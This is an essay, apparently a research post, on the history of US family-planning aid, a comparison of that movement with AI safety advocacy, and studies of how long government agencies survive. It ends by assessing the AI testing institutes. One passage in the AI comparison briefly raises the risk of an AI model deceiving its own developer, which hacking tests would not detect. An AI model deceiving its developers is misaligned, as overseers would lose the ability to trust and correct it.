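The Population Council and most of its allies had rejected compulsion. But Ehrlich and his wife Anne had proposed in 1972 making it illegal to have a third child, and the whole movement had spent years describing population growth as an emergency. Hodgson and Watkins argue that people therefore associated the movement with what the Indian and Chinese governments did. Connelly's book is a harsh account of a century of such mistakes. The journalist Nicholas Kristof (Kristof, in *Matthew Connelly*) accepted the evidence but thought Connelly failed to say how much better off people are because of family planning.

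The women's movement changed sides more gradually. In 1973 the National Organization for Women and Zero Population Growth, a campaign group whose first president was Ehrlich, lobbied together against a constitutional ban on abortion. Other feminists had begun to question whose interests the programmes served. In 1977 the National Women's Health Network won fuller warnings about the risks of the contraceptive pill, against the wishes of drug companies and neo-Malthusians. Feminist groups twice helped block American approval of Depo-Provera, an injected contraceptive that USAID supported. They also accused the agency of sending poor countries its stock of the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device withdrawn in the United States after it caused infections and sterility.

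Neo-Malthusians liked long-lasting contraceptives that needed little effort from the user. Many feminists were suspicious of these methods because they could leave the decision with a doctor or an official. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations cut their funding sharply between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s, so the movement depended more on public money just as the government was about to turn against it.

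### Mexico City and the money

Opponents of family planning inside the Reagan administration tried to remove all overseas family planning aid from the 1983 budget but failed, and the funding kept rising until 1985. At the 1984 UN population conference in Mexico City, the American delegation declared that population growth was in itself "a neutral phenomenon" for economic development. Hodgson and Watkins attribute the statement mainly to domestic politics, since Reagan was facing an election and did not want conservatives to think he was excusing abortion or compulsory birth control. *International Population Assistance and Family Planning Programs* (Nowels and Veillette, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how many developing countries had moved the other way since Bucharest and now wanted to slow their population growth.

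Under the new Mexico City policy, foreign organisations lost American family planning money if they performed or promoted abortion, even with money from other sources. The International Planned Parenthood Federation, one of the largest recipients, had lost all its USAID support by 1985. That year Congress also passed the Kemp-Kasten amendment, which bars aid to any organisation that "as determined by the President" supports coercive abortion or involuntary sterilisation. USAID then withheld $25 million from the UN population fund because of its work in China. This was about a fifth of the fund's budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Denies $25 Million to U.N. Fund Over China Family Planning*. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports family planning, notes that the administration treated the fund's presence in China as indirect support for coercion, but did not accuse it of direct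 support.

The table shows American family planning aid over time, with figures mostly from PAI's *Cents and Sensibility* and its 2025 history. The amounts are not strictly comparable, because some are earmarks, some are amounts Congress approved, and others are amounts the agency spent. Only some include the UN fund.

| Budget year | Amount | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–67 | $10.5 million in total | USAID's first projects |
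| 1968 | $35 million | First earmark |
| 1969 | $50 million | Nixon takes office |
| 1974 | Over $100 million | Nixon's last year |
| 1981 | Over $200 million | Reagan takes office |
| 1985 | $288 million, or over $300 million on PAI's count | Peak under Reagan |
| 1987 | $235 million | Mexico City policy in force; no money for the UN fund |
| 1988 | $247 million | Agency's spending |
| 1995 | Nearly $580 million | Democratic president and Congress; highest ever after inflation |
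| 1996 | $356 million | New Republican majority in Congress |
| 1997–2000 | $385 million a year | Clinton and Congress in dispute |
| 2006 | $432 million, plus $34 million set aside for the UN fund | George W. Bush had withheld the UN money for four years running |
| 2009 | $545 million | Barack Obama takes office |
| 2010 | $648.5 million | Democrats control Congress |
| 2011–2024 | About $600 million a year | Little change under three presidents |
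| 2025 | $607.5 million approved | Trump ends most projects |
| 2026 | $607.5 million approved | No family planning projects left at the State Department |

Funding fell after Mexico City, but by less than the speeches might suggest. Fornos (1988), the head of the Population Institute, complained in his letter *Population* of a drop of nearly a fifth in the two years after 1985, and noted that Congress had approved more than the administration requested in half of its budgets. In cash terms, the agency still spent more in 1988 than in the year Reagan took office, though inflation had probably removed the gain.

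George H. W. Bush, the next president, had sponsored Title X and, while ambassador to the United Nations, had written the foreword to a history of the movement. Once he was in office, though, his party's position on abortion mattered more than his long commitment to the cause. In 1989 he vetoed a $14 billion aid bill because it included $15 million for the UN fund. He also kept a Reagan rule that stopped Title X clinics from advising patients about abortion. In 1991 the House tried to block that rule over his veto, with the support of 53 Republicans, but fell a dozen votes short.

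The movement's worst funding cut before 2025 came while Bill Clinton, an ally, was president. Clinton repealed the Mexico City policy in January 1993, but Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 election and tried to write the policy into law. Mark Hatfield, the Republican chairman of the Senate's spending committee, helped to defeat the attempt. House Republicans accepted a lower family planning budget instead, which USAID could spend only after a delay and in small monthly instalments. Hodgson and Watkins put the agency's family planning budget for 1996 at 14 per cent of the previous year's spending, presumably because of these delays.

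### What the clinics and the aid staff kept

USAID's population programme gave up the movement's original purpose, slowing population growth, before it lost most of its money. Congress had told the agency in 1973 to help reduce the rate of population growth, and that law was still in force when auditors from the General Accounting Office examined the programme in 1989. Their report, *AID's Population Program* (1990), found that officials no longer treated slower growth as a goal and would not raise the subject with a foreign government unless that government raised it first. The agency had no projects to persuade people to have smaller families. It now justified its work by the health of mothers and children and the right of couples to choose.

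The officials also told the auditors that their projects had not changed, which was broadly true in the clinics. Staff still delivered contraceptives, trained health workers and ran surveys. A senior official said that the agency had written its 1982 policy so broadly that it needed no revision after Mexico City. Hodgson and Watkins conclude that the population staff protected their budget and their office by staying well away from abortion and presenting family planning as part of maternal and child health. The law stated the original purpose, but the staff did not pursue it under a president who disagreed.

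By 1990 USAID reported that more than 200 million people were using family planning services. Sixty-nine countries had a full population policy by 1991, so foreign officials had their own reasons to keep the clinics open. Developing countries and their citizens were probably paying for most of the work by then, since donors gave only about $1 billion of the estimated $4.5 billion to $5 billion spent worldwide each year in the mid-1990s.

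This supports the idea that a programme lasts when many people depend on it, but does not prove it. The patients lived abroad and had no vote in American elections, so members of Congress from both parties and organisations such as PAI had to defend the programme for them. PAI also wrote much of this history, and it gives most of the credit to its friends in Congress. The record shows a clear difference between decisions a president could take alone and those that needed Congress. Population Connection (2026), formerly Zero Population Growth, points out that since Reagan every Republican president has withheld money from the UN fund and every Democratic one has restored it. Funding for the agency's own programmes also rose and fell, but no president before 2025 managed to end it.

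### A new purpose at Cairo

The change of purpose became official international policy at the UN conference in Cairo in 1994. The agreement never uses the phrase "population problem". It opposes targets, quotas and incentives in family planning programmes, and says the programmes should aim for reproductive health, which includes a woman's freedom to decide whether and when to have children. It also says, however, that slower population growth has given countries more time to deal with poverty and protect the environment.

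Feminists achieved this partly by working inside the institutions they had criticised. The International Women's Health Coalition, which did the most preparatory work, began with a grant from the Population Crisis Committee, which Draper had helped to found and which is now called PAI. The coalition's president, Joan Dunlop, had advised Rockefeller on population, and her deputy, Adrienne Germain, had worked at the Ford Foundation. In January 1994 the foundation paid for a meeting in Rio de Janeiro where more than 200 women, many of them hostile to all population programmes, agreed to take a common position to the conference. Timothy Wirth, the State Department official in charge of the American preparations, started with an environmentalist's concern about population size, and feminists spent about a year persuading him to put women's rights first.

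Neo-Malthusians and feminists needed each other. After the Cold War, neo-Malthusians could no longer appeal to Washington's fear that overcrowded countries would turn communist. Economists had also become less sure that population growth kept countries poor. The American National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1986 that slower population growth would help most developing countries, but its wording was too cautious to support claims of a crisis. Feminists offered committed supporters and a non-economic case for population programmes. In return, they gained a claim on the movement's budgets and clinics.

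Few people thought this showed agreement. Bella Abzug, a former congresswoman who led another women's group, asked during preparations for the conference whether talk of women's empowerment was "just more carrots". Charles Westoff, a demographer at Princeton, called the conference a success for women's health advocates and a disappointment for many people worried about population growth. Three years later, Hodgson and Watkins expected the alliance to break as soon as circumstances changed.

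Hodgson and Watkins seem to have been too pessimistic. Population Connection still exists to limit population growth, but its case for American aid in 2026 begins with women who die in pregnancy and childbirth. PAI calls itself a champion of reproductive health and rights. As Hodgson and Watkins did foresee, the alliance with feminists also made the feminists' opponents into opponents of the movement. A programme presented as a matter of reproductive rights is a more obvious target for anti-abortion politicians than one presented as a response to famine.

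### The end of the American programme

In early 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and then dismantled USAID. It cancelled family planning awards although Congress had just renewed the $607.5 million budget. Devex's *US pulls away from family planning* reported that the administration had ended 90 per cent of the agency's reproductive health programmes and withdrawn from the UN population fund. The administration also extended the Mexico City policy to organisations whose work involved "gender ideology" or diversity. The State Department took over what remained of foreign aid, which no longer included family planning.

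Congress kept funding family planning aid. On 3 February 2026 Trump signed a budget that left it at the same level for the sixteenth year in a row, according to PAI's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*. Two months later the White House proposed a 2027 budget that would cut the programme to nothing, according to PAI's *Zero Sum Game* (2026), and said that aid should not support "unfettered access to birth control". In his first term, Trump had also proposed no funding for 2018, and Congress had restored the whole sum. In 2025, however, he closed the agency that spent the money. Earlier presidents who disliked the programme had mostly changed its rules and left its staff in place.

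The Population Institute (2026), an advocacy group, estimated that 47.6 million women and couples could go without modern contraception over a year as a result, leading to 17.1 million unintended pregnancies and about 34,000 deaths. These figures are roughly twice what the government claimed when the programme was running. *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review*, from the health research group KFF, quotes an official estimate that American aid would reach up to 24 million women and couples in 2023, preventing 8.1 million unintended pregnancies and 14,000 maternal deaths.

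Other donors are unlikely to fill the gap. The United States had supplied 41 per cent of donor governments' money for family planning, according to Devex's *Family planning faces 'funding emergency' as top donors cut aid budgets* (2025). The other donors would have had to nearly double their contributions in 2025 to replace it, KFF calculated in *Donor Government Funding for Family Planning in 2024*, and several were already planning cuts.

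Most of the clinics do not depend on donors, however. Population Connection puts current spending on contraceptive services in developing countries at $7.1 billion a year, so the American contribution was less than a tenth of the total. The poorest countries probably depend on donors much more heavily. Still, the programmes that other governments adopted and now largely pay for may be the movement's most durable result, because no American president can close them.

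### The comparison with AI safety

Writers have compared the population control and AI safety movements mainly by their forecasts. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, compares Ehrlich to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, and calls both men fatalists. It quotes Yudkowsky as saying that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of reaching kindergarten. The newsletter is right that the famines Ehrlich predicted did not come, but a failed forecast about food is little evidence about whether a forecast about AI is correct. There seems to be no published comparison of how the two movements gained and lost access to government.

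The population control and AI safety movements had similar early years. Rich donors, mainly Rockefeller and Ford in demography and Open Philanthropy in AI policy, paid for research before governments were interested and funded fellowships to train people who might later advise officials. Both movements relied heavily on a few well-placed supporters. Most Americans worried about population in 1970 and wanted more regulation of AI in 2024, but this did not protect either movement, because neither had a large bloc of voters ready to punish a politician who changed sides.

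Both movements also gained allies whose main concern was national security. Cold War fears helped secure funding for contraception for about forty years, and that support faded when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials now test AI models largely because they fear cyberattacks, and Republicans value the American testing centre for its reports on Chinese models. AI safety advocates could lose this support if those worries faded or security agencies took over all the testing, whether or not AI had become safer.

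Poorer countries raised similar objections to population control and AI safety. At Bucharest they asked for economic development before population control, and at the New Delhi summit in 2026 many were more worried about missing out on AI than about its dangers. AI safety advocates have a better answer, because the rules they have asked for so far fall mainly on a few of the world's richest companies, and nobody has forced poor people to undergo surgery in the name of AI safety. But advocates who want governments to track advanced chips or stop the most powerful models would be asking people in other countries to give something up, and those people may want a say.

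New crop varieties reduced the fear of famine, and fertility in developing countries fell from 4.1 children per woman in 1980 to 3.0 in 2005, although the decline was smaller outside China. Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline the population programmes caused. If they caused much of it, the movement lost urgency partly because its remedy worked. The fear has since reversed, and Arc's *The Population Panic, Then and Now* describes how Elon Musk and Vice President JD Vance worry about too few births in rich countries.

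Concern about AI has grown as the technology has improved, and models can now carry out the kind of cyberattack that advocates warned about in 2023. This does not confirm their prediction of human extinction, which nobody can test in the same way. Advocates who attach dates to that prediction risk being proved wrong, as Ehrlich did.

USAID's clinics had millions of patients, while the AI testing institutes serve a much smaller number of officials, companies and researchers. The most important difference, though, is that the clinics went on serving the neo-Malthusians' purpose after the agency had dropped it, because a woman who uses contraception has fewer children whatever the government's reason for supplying it. By contrast, a test of whether an AI model can break into a bank's network will not show whether it would deceive its own developer. A government that tests only for hacking may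 therefore keep the institute and its staff and still learn very little about deception, the danger that worried the advocates most.

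## How often US government bodies and orders outlive their makers

The American family planning programme ran for more than fifty years after Lyndon Johnson, who started it, left office. To find out whether that is unusual, political scientists have tracked hundreds of agencies, programmes and executive orders from creation to termination.

### Are agencies immortal?

Herbert Kaufman concluded in *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976) that US government agencies are generally durable, though some do close. He compared the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 on the earlier list, 27 had gone, or about 15 per cent in fifty years.

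Kaufman's method missed many closures. For example, an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 is on neither of his lists. Lewis made this objection in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) and added that Kaufman had looked only inside the cabinet departments, where agencies may be safer.

Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, which lists every agency abolished since 1933, to follow 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. He found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the share as 62 per cent, but his figures come to 59 per cent, the number in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. He counted an agency as ended only if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed together.

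An agency's work often continues after the agency closes. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. But the Bureau of Mines, which Congress closed the same year, lost most of its functions as well as its staff.

### What a hazard rate measures

The 59 per cent figure mixes agencies that had fifty years in which to end with others that had one or two. A hazard rate avoids this problem by measuring the chance that something will end in a given year if it has lasted until then, like the death rate among people of a certain age.

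Lewis's data contain 6,550 agency-years, one for each year that each agency existed. Dividing the 251 closures by that total gives an average closure rate of about 3.8 per cent a year. If 3.8 per cent of the remaining agencies closed each year, about 68 of every 100 new agencies would be left after ten years and half after eighteen.

The hazard varies by agency and by year. Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each condition raises or lowers the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes as an agency ages. The hazard was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's founding. Such presidents were in office for 46 per cent of the agency-years, so the average of 3.8 per cent a year corresponds to roughly 2.9 per cent under a president of the founding party and 4.9 per cent under a president of another party. Over a four-year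 term, the risks are about 11 per cent and 18 per cent respectively.

The hazard also roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had no branch from which to protect it. It was highest when full control passed from one party to the other. Whether an agency had its own line in the budget, which Lewis used as a sign of size, made no clear difference to its chances of survival.

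Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used a corrected version of the same data to study how an agency's risk of ending changes with age. After they removed temporary bodies and some errors, 398 agencies remained, of which 227 had ended. The economist Anthony Downs had argued in 1967 that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". Others expected the risk to rise with age, because an agency's founders protect it at first and then lose power.

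Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being closed rises in its first years and later falls. They are less sure when it peaks, giving about five years in one part of the paper and twelve in another. The method that assumes least about the shape of the curve points to year two or year five. They suggest that politicians learn about an agency mainly when something goes wrong, which is rare. Because a closure is hard to undo, politicians wait for that evidence before deciding. This explanation fits the curve, but Carpenter and Lewis had no data on scandals or failures to test it directly.

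They also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government's deficit was larger, though politicians nearly always justify closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay severance, move the agency's work elsewhere and win over its supporters.

An agency's chance of survival depended a great deal on how it began. The table shows approximate yearly risks of termination based on Carpenter and Lewis's estimates, without accounting for other differences between the agencies.

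| How the agency began | Risk compared with an agency founded by executive order | Approximate yearly risk | Left after ten years, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | About a third | 2.4% | 78 |
| Order by a department | About two-thirds | 4.7% | 62 |
| President's executive order | Same | 6.8% | 49 |

Lewis argues that an agency with a statute is harder to abolish and better able to win the support of the committees that oversee and fund it. Congress can go further and insulate an agency from the president's control. In a later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) worried that if insulated agencies last longest, each president will inherit a government that is harder to direct. According to Carpenter and Lewis, Lewis's research found that some kinds of insulated agency last longer than others.

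### Programmes and executive orders

A programme can end while its agency continues. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reported that cuts, changes and closures were all common, and more so after control of Congress switched parties. Many programmes ended in Ronald Reagan's first year.

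In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that these programmes had a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year of "mutating or dying" during their first decade. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of them would do so within ten years. Programmes are therefore not much more likely to survive than agencies, though the figure includes some that changed but continued.

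Most executive orders remain in force, at least on paper, though they seem the easiest to end. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied survival analysis to the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She explained an order's lifespan partly by its own features and partly by the politics of later years.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, repeated her analysis and extended it to January 2021. Presidents had revoked about 1,600 of roughly 6,500 orders, or a quarter. They also found errors in the original data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. Most of the estimates changed size or even direction depending on which other factors the analysis included. The most consistent result, and the least surprising, was that presidents revoke more orders from predecessors they disagree with.

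Counts of revoked orders include housekeeping as well as political reversals. An order Reagan issued in 1986 cancelled more than 360 others, about 23 per cent of the revocations in Thrower's data, and the White House called them "obsolete or inactive". Presidents can also weaken an order without revoking it. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later study of the same subject, presidents revoked 31 per cent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent.

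The historical average may also understate the risk that a new president will revoke an order. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. In January 2025, Trump revoked a much larger batch, including Biden's AI order.

Lowande and Poznansky were mainly interested in orders whose results a successor cannot easily undo, such as those that sell land, release secrets or move equipment. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of these, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. In 2015, for example, Obama ordered police forces to return some surplus army equipment, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the army had already destroyed much of the equipment and the police got nothing back. Apart from its finished studies, Biden's AI order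 left little that a successor could not easily undo.

### Who would lose by repeal?

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens to reforms after the politicians who passed them move on. It argues that passing a law settles much less than its supporters think, because the groups they defeated are still there and usually come back. A reform lasts when it changes who those groups are and what they want. People come to rely on its benefits, firms invest on the assumption that it will continue, and the organisations that ran the old system close or find other work. Repeal would then hurt people who may have had no part in passing the reform.

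His main example of success is airline deregulation. In 1978 Congress voted to stop controlling fares and routes, and in 1985 it closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had controlled them. New airlines entered the market and the old ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Anyone who wanted to restore the old system would have had to persuade the airlines to abandon those investments and also recreate the agency, so closing it helped the reform last.

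The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, eroded. Congress cut tax rates and paid for it by closing many loopholes. The benefits were spread thinly over millions of taxpayers, while each lost loophole had a group that badly wanted it back. The congressional committees that grant tax breaks also kept the power to do so, and within a few years they were handing out new ones.

Rules on advanced AI look more like the tax reform. If they work, everyone becomes a little safer and few people notice, while a handful of rich companies bear the cost. Advocates could change this only if the rules created users or businesses, such as auditors, that would be worse off if the rules were repealed.

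A president may be able to start that process alone. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a mathematical model in which an executive action, while in force, strengthens the groups that gain from it, and this later softens opposition. Weak groups may need a sympathetic president to get started, since Congress would not act for them. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

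Benefits do not always protect a law either. Scheffler (2024) studied the Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health insurance law, and found that Congress and the courts had repealed or cut back several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect. For example, Congress repealed a tax on expensive employer health plans in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Scheffler attributes these losses partly to a trade-off between getting a law passed and making it hard to undo.

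This weakens the simple claim that governments cannot take away what they have given, but it fits Patashnik's account fairly well. A provision that has not taken effect has no beneficiaries. Politicians often delay the difficult parts of a law to get it passed, which gives opponents time to remove those parts before anyone depends on them.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The closest American precedent for a government body of AI experts is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology. Congress created it by statute in 1972, when members felt outmatched by the experts working for the president. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. By 1995 it had 143 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year.

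Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, taking the House for the first time in forty years. They had promised to cut government and wanted to begin with Congress's own spending. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment said its studies took too long to help with a vote and other congressional bodies could do the work. Some had distrusted it since the 1980s, when its reports cast doubt on Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

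According to Carpenter and Lewis, the budget was the official reason for closing the office but not the only one. Many Republicans thought the office had expanded without permission into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Democrats had tolerated this expansion while they controlled Congress.

The office's most prominent defender was a Republican, Amo Houghton of New York, who had run the glassmaker Corning. With Democratic help, he persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the Senate did not agree, and the final budget paid only for closing the office. It shut at the end of September 1995.

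Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law and could reopen if Congress funded it. In 2019 House Democrats tried to provide $6 million to reopen it, but the final budget left the money out.

Other bodies slowly took over part of the Office of Technology Assessment's work, but Congress had to rebuild the expertise. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, carried out a trial technology assessment in 2002 on identifying people at the border by their fingerprints and faces. Renamed the Government Accountability Office, it set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, more than twenty years after the Office of Technology Assessment closed. It publishes far fewer assessments than the old office did.

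The office belonged to Congress, so it had no defenders in another branch, and the new majority could close it by not funding it. This left it vulnerable despite its statute, its 23-year history and a Democrat in the White House, all of which should have helped protect it. Few people would lose much if it closed, because its readers were members of Congress and their staff, who could get advice elsewhere.

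### A small expert body without a statute

The American and British AI institutes have even less legal protection than the Office of Technology Assessment had, because government departments set them up without a law. In Carpenter and Lewis's data, agencies founded this way ended at about twice the rate of those created by statute. Both institutes are also near the age at which agencies are most likely to end.

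The American institute faced two further risks in 2025, a president from the other party and one-party control of government. Lewis estimates that together they roughly triple the yearly risk of closure, compared with a friendly president and divided government, the conditions under which Biden's officials founded the institute. If that risk was about 14 per cent, three times the average for bodies founded by a department, three out of four such bodies would still be open after two years. The institute's survival to the end of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

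Republicans lose control of Congress in January 2027, and divided government lowers the risk that an agency will be closed. An office without a statute will gain less from this than most agencies, because it can be closed without Congress's consent. Even a statute might not save it, since the Office of Technology Assessment had one and closed because Congress withdrew its funding.

The American institute's small budget does not protect it much either. The Office of Technology Assessment cost only about twice as much, and closing it let a new majority show that it was serious about cutting spending.

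Patashnik's account suggests that advocates should worry most about who uses a government body. The Office of Technology Assessment gave general advice to people who had other advisers. A testing institute that gives security agencies or companies something they can't easily get elsewhere is better placed to last, but those users will defend only the work they need.

The evidence on other British bodies is less encouraging than the British institute's own record. James, Petrovsky and colleagues followed executive agencies, semi-independent units inside British ministries, from 1989 to 2012. They found that ministers tended to close agencies created by earlier ministers, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that met their targets were no less likely to be closed, and the bodies that replaced closed agencies performed no better. The British institute also depends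 on ministers, and its tests have made it well known, though it is not an executive agency.

All these comparisons are rough. Lewis left out research and advisory bodies and offices too small for the government directory, so a centre inside another agency would probably not be in his data. His records stop in 1997, and a statute may protect a body less than it did then if a president dismisses staff and cancels contracts before Congress has agreed, as Trump did with foreign aid in 2025.

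Survival studies also show little about what an agency does while it is open. Lewis would not count a name change as a death, even if officials had dropped some of the agency's original work. Carpenter and Lewis left out agencies that survived in law after losing their effectiveness, because they considered such cases rare. By these rules the American AI institute counts as having survived, though it has had three names and has stopped publishing its tests of new American models.
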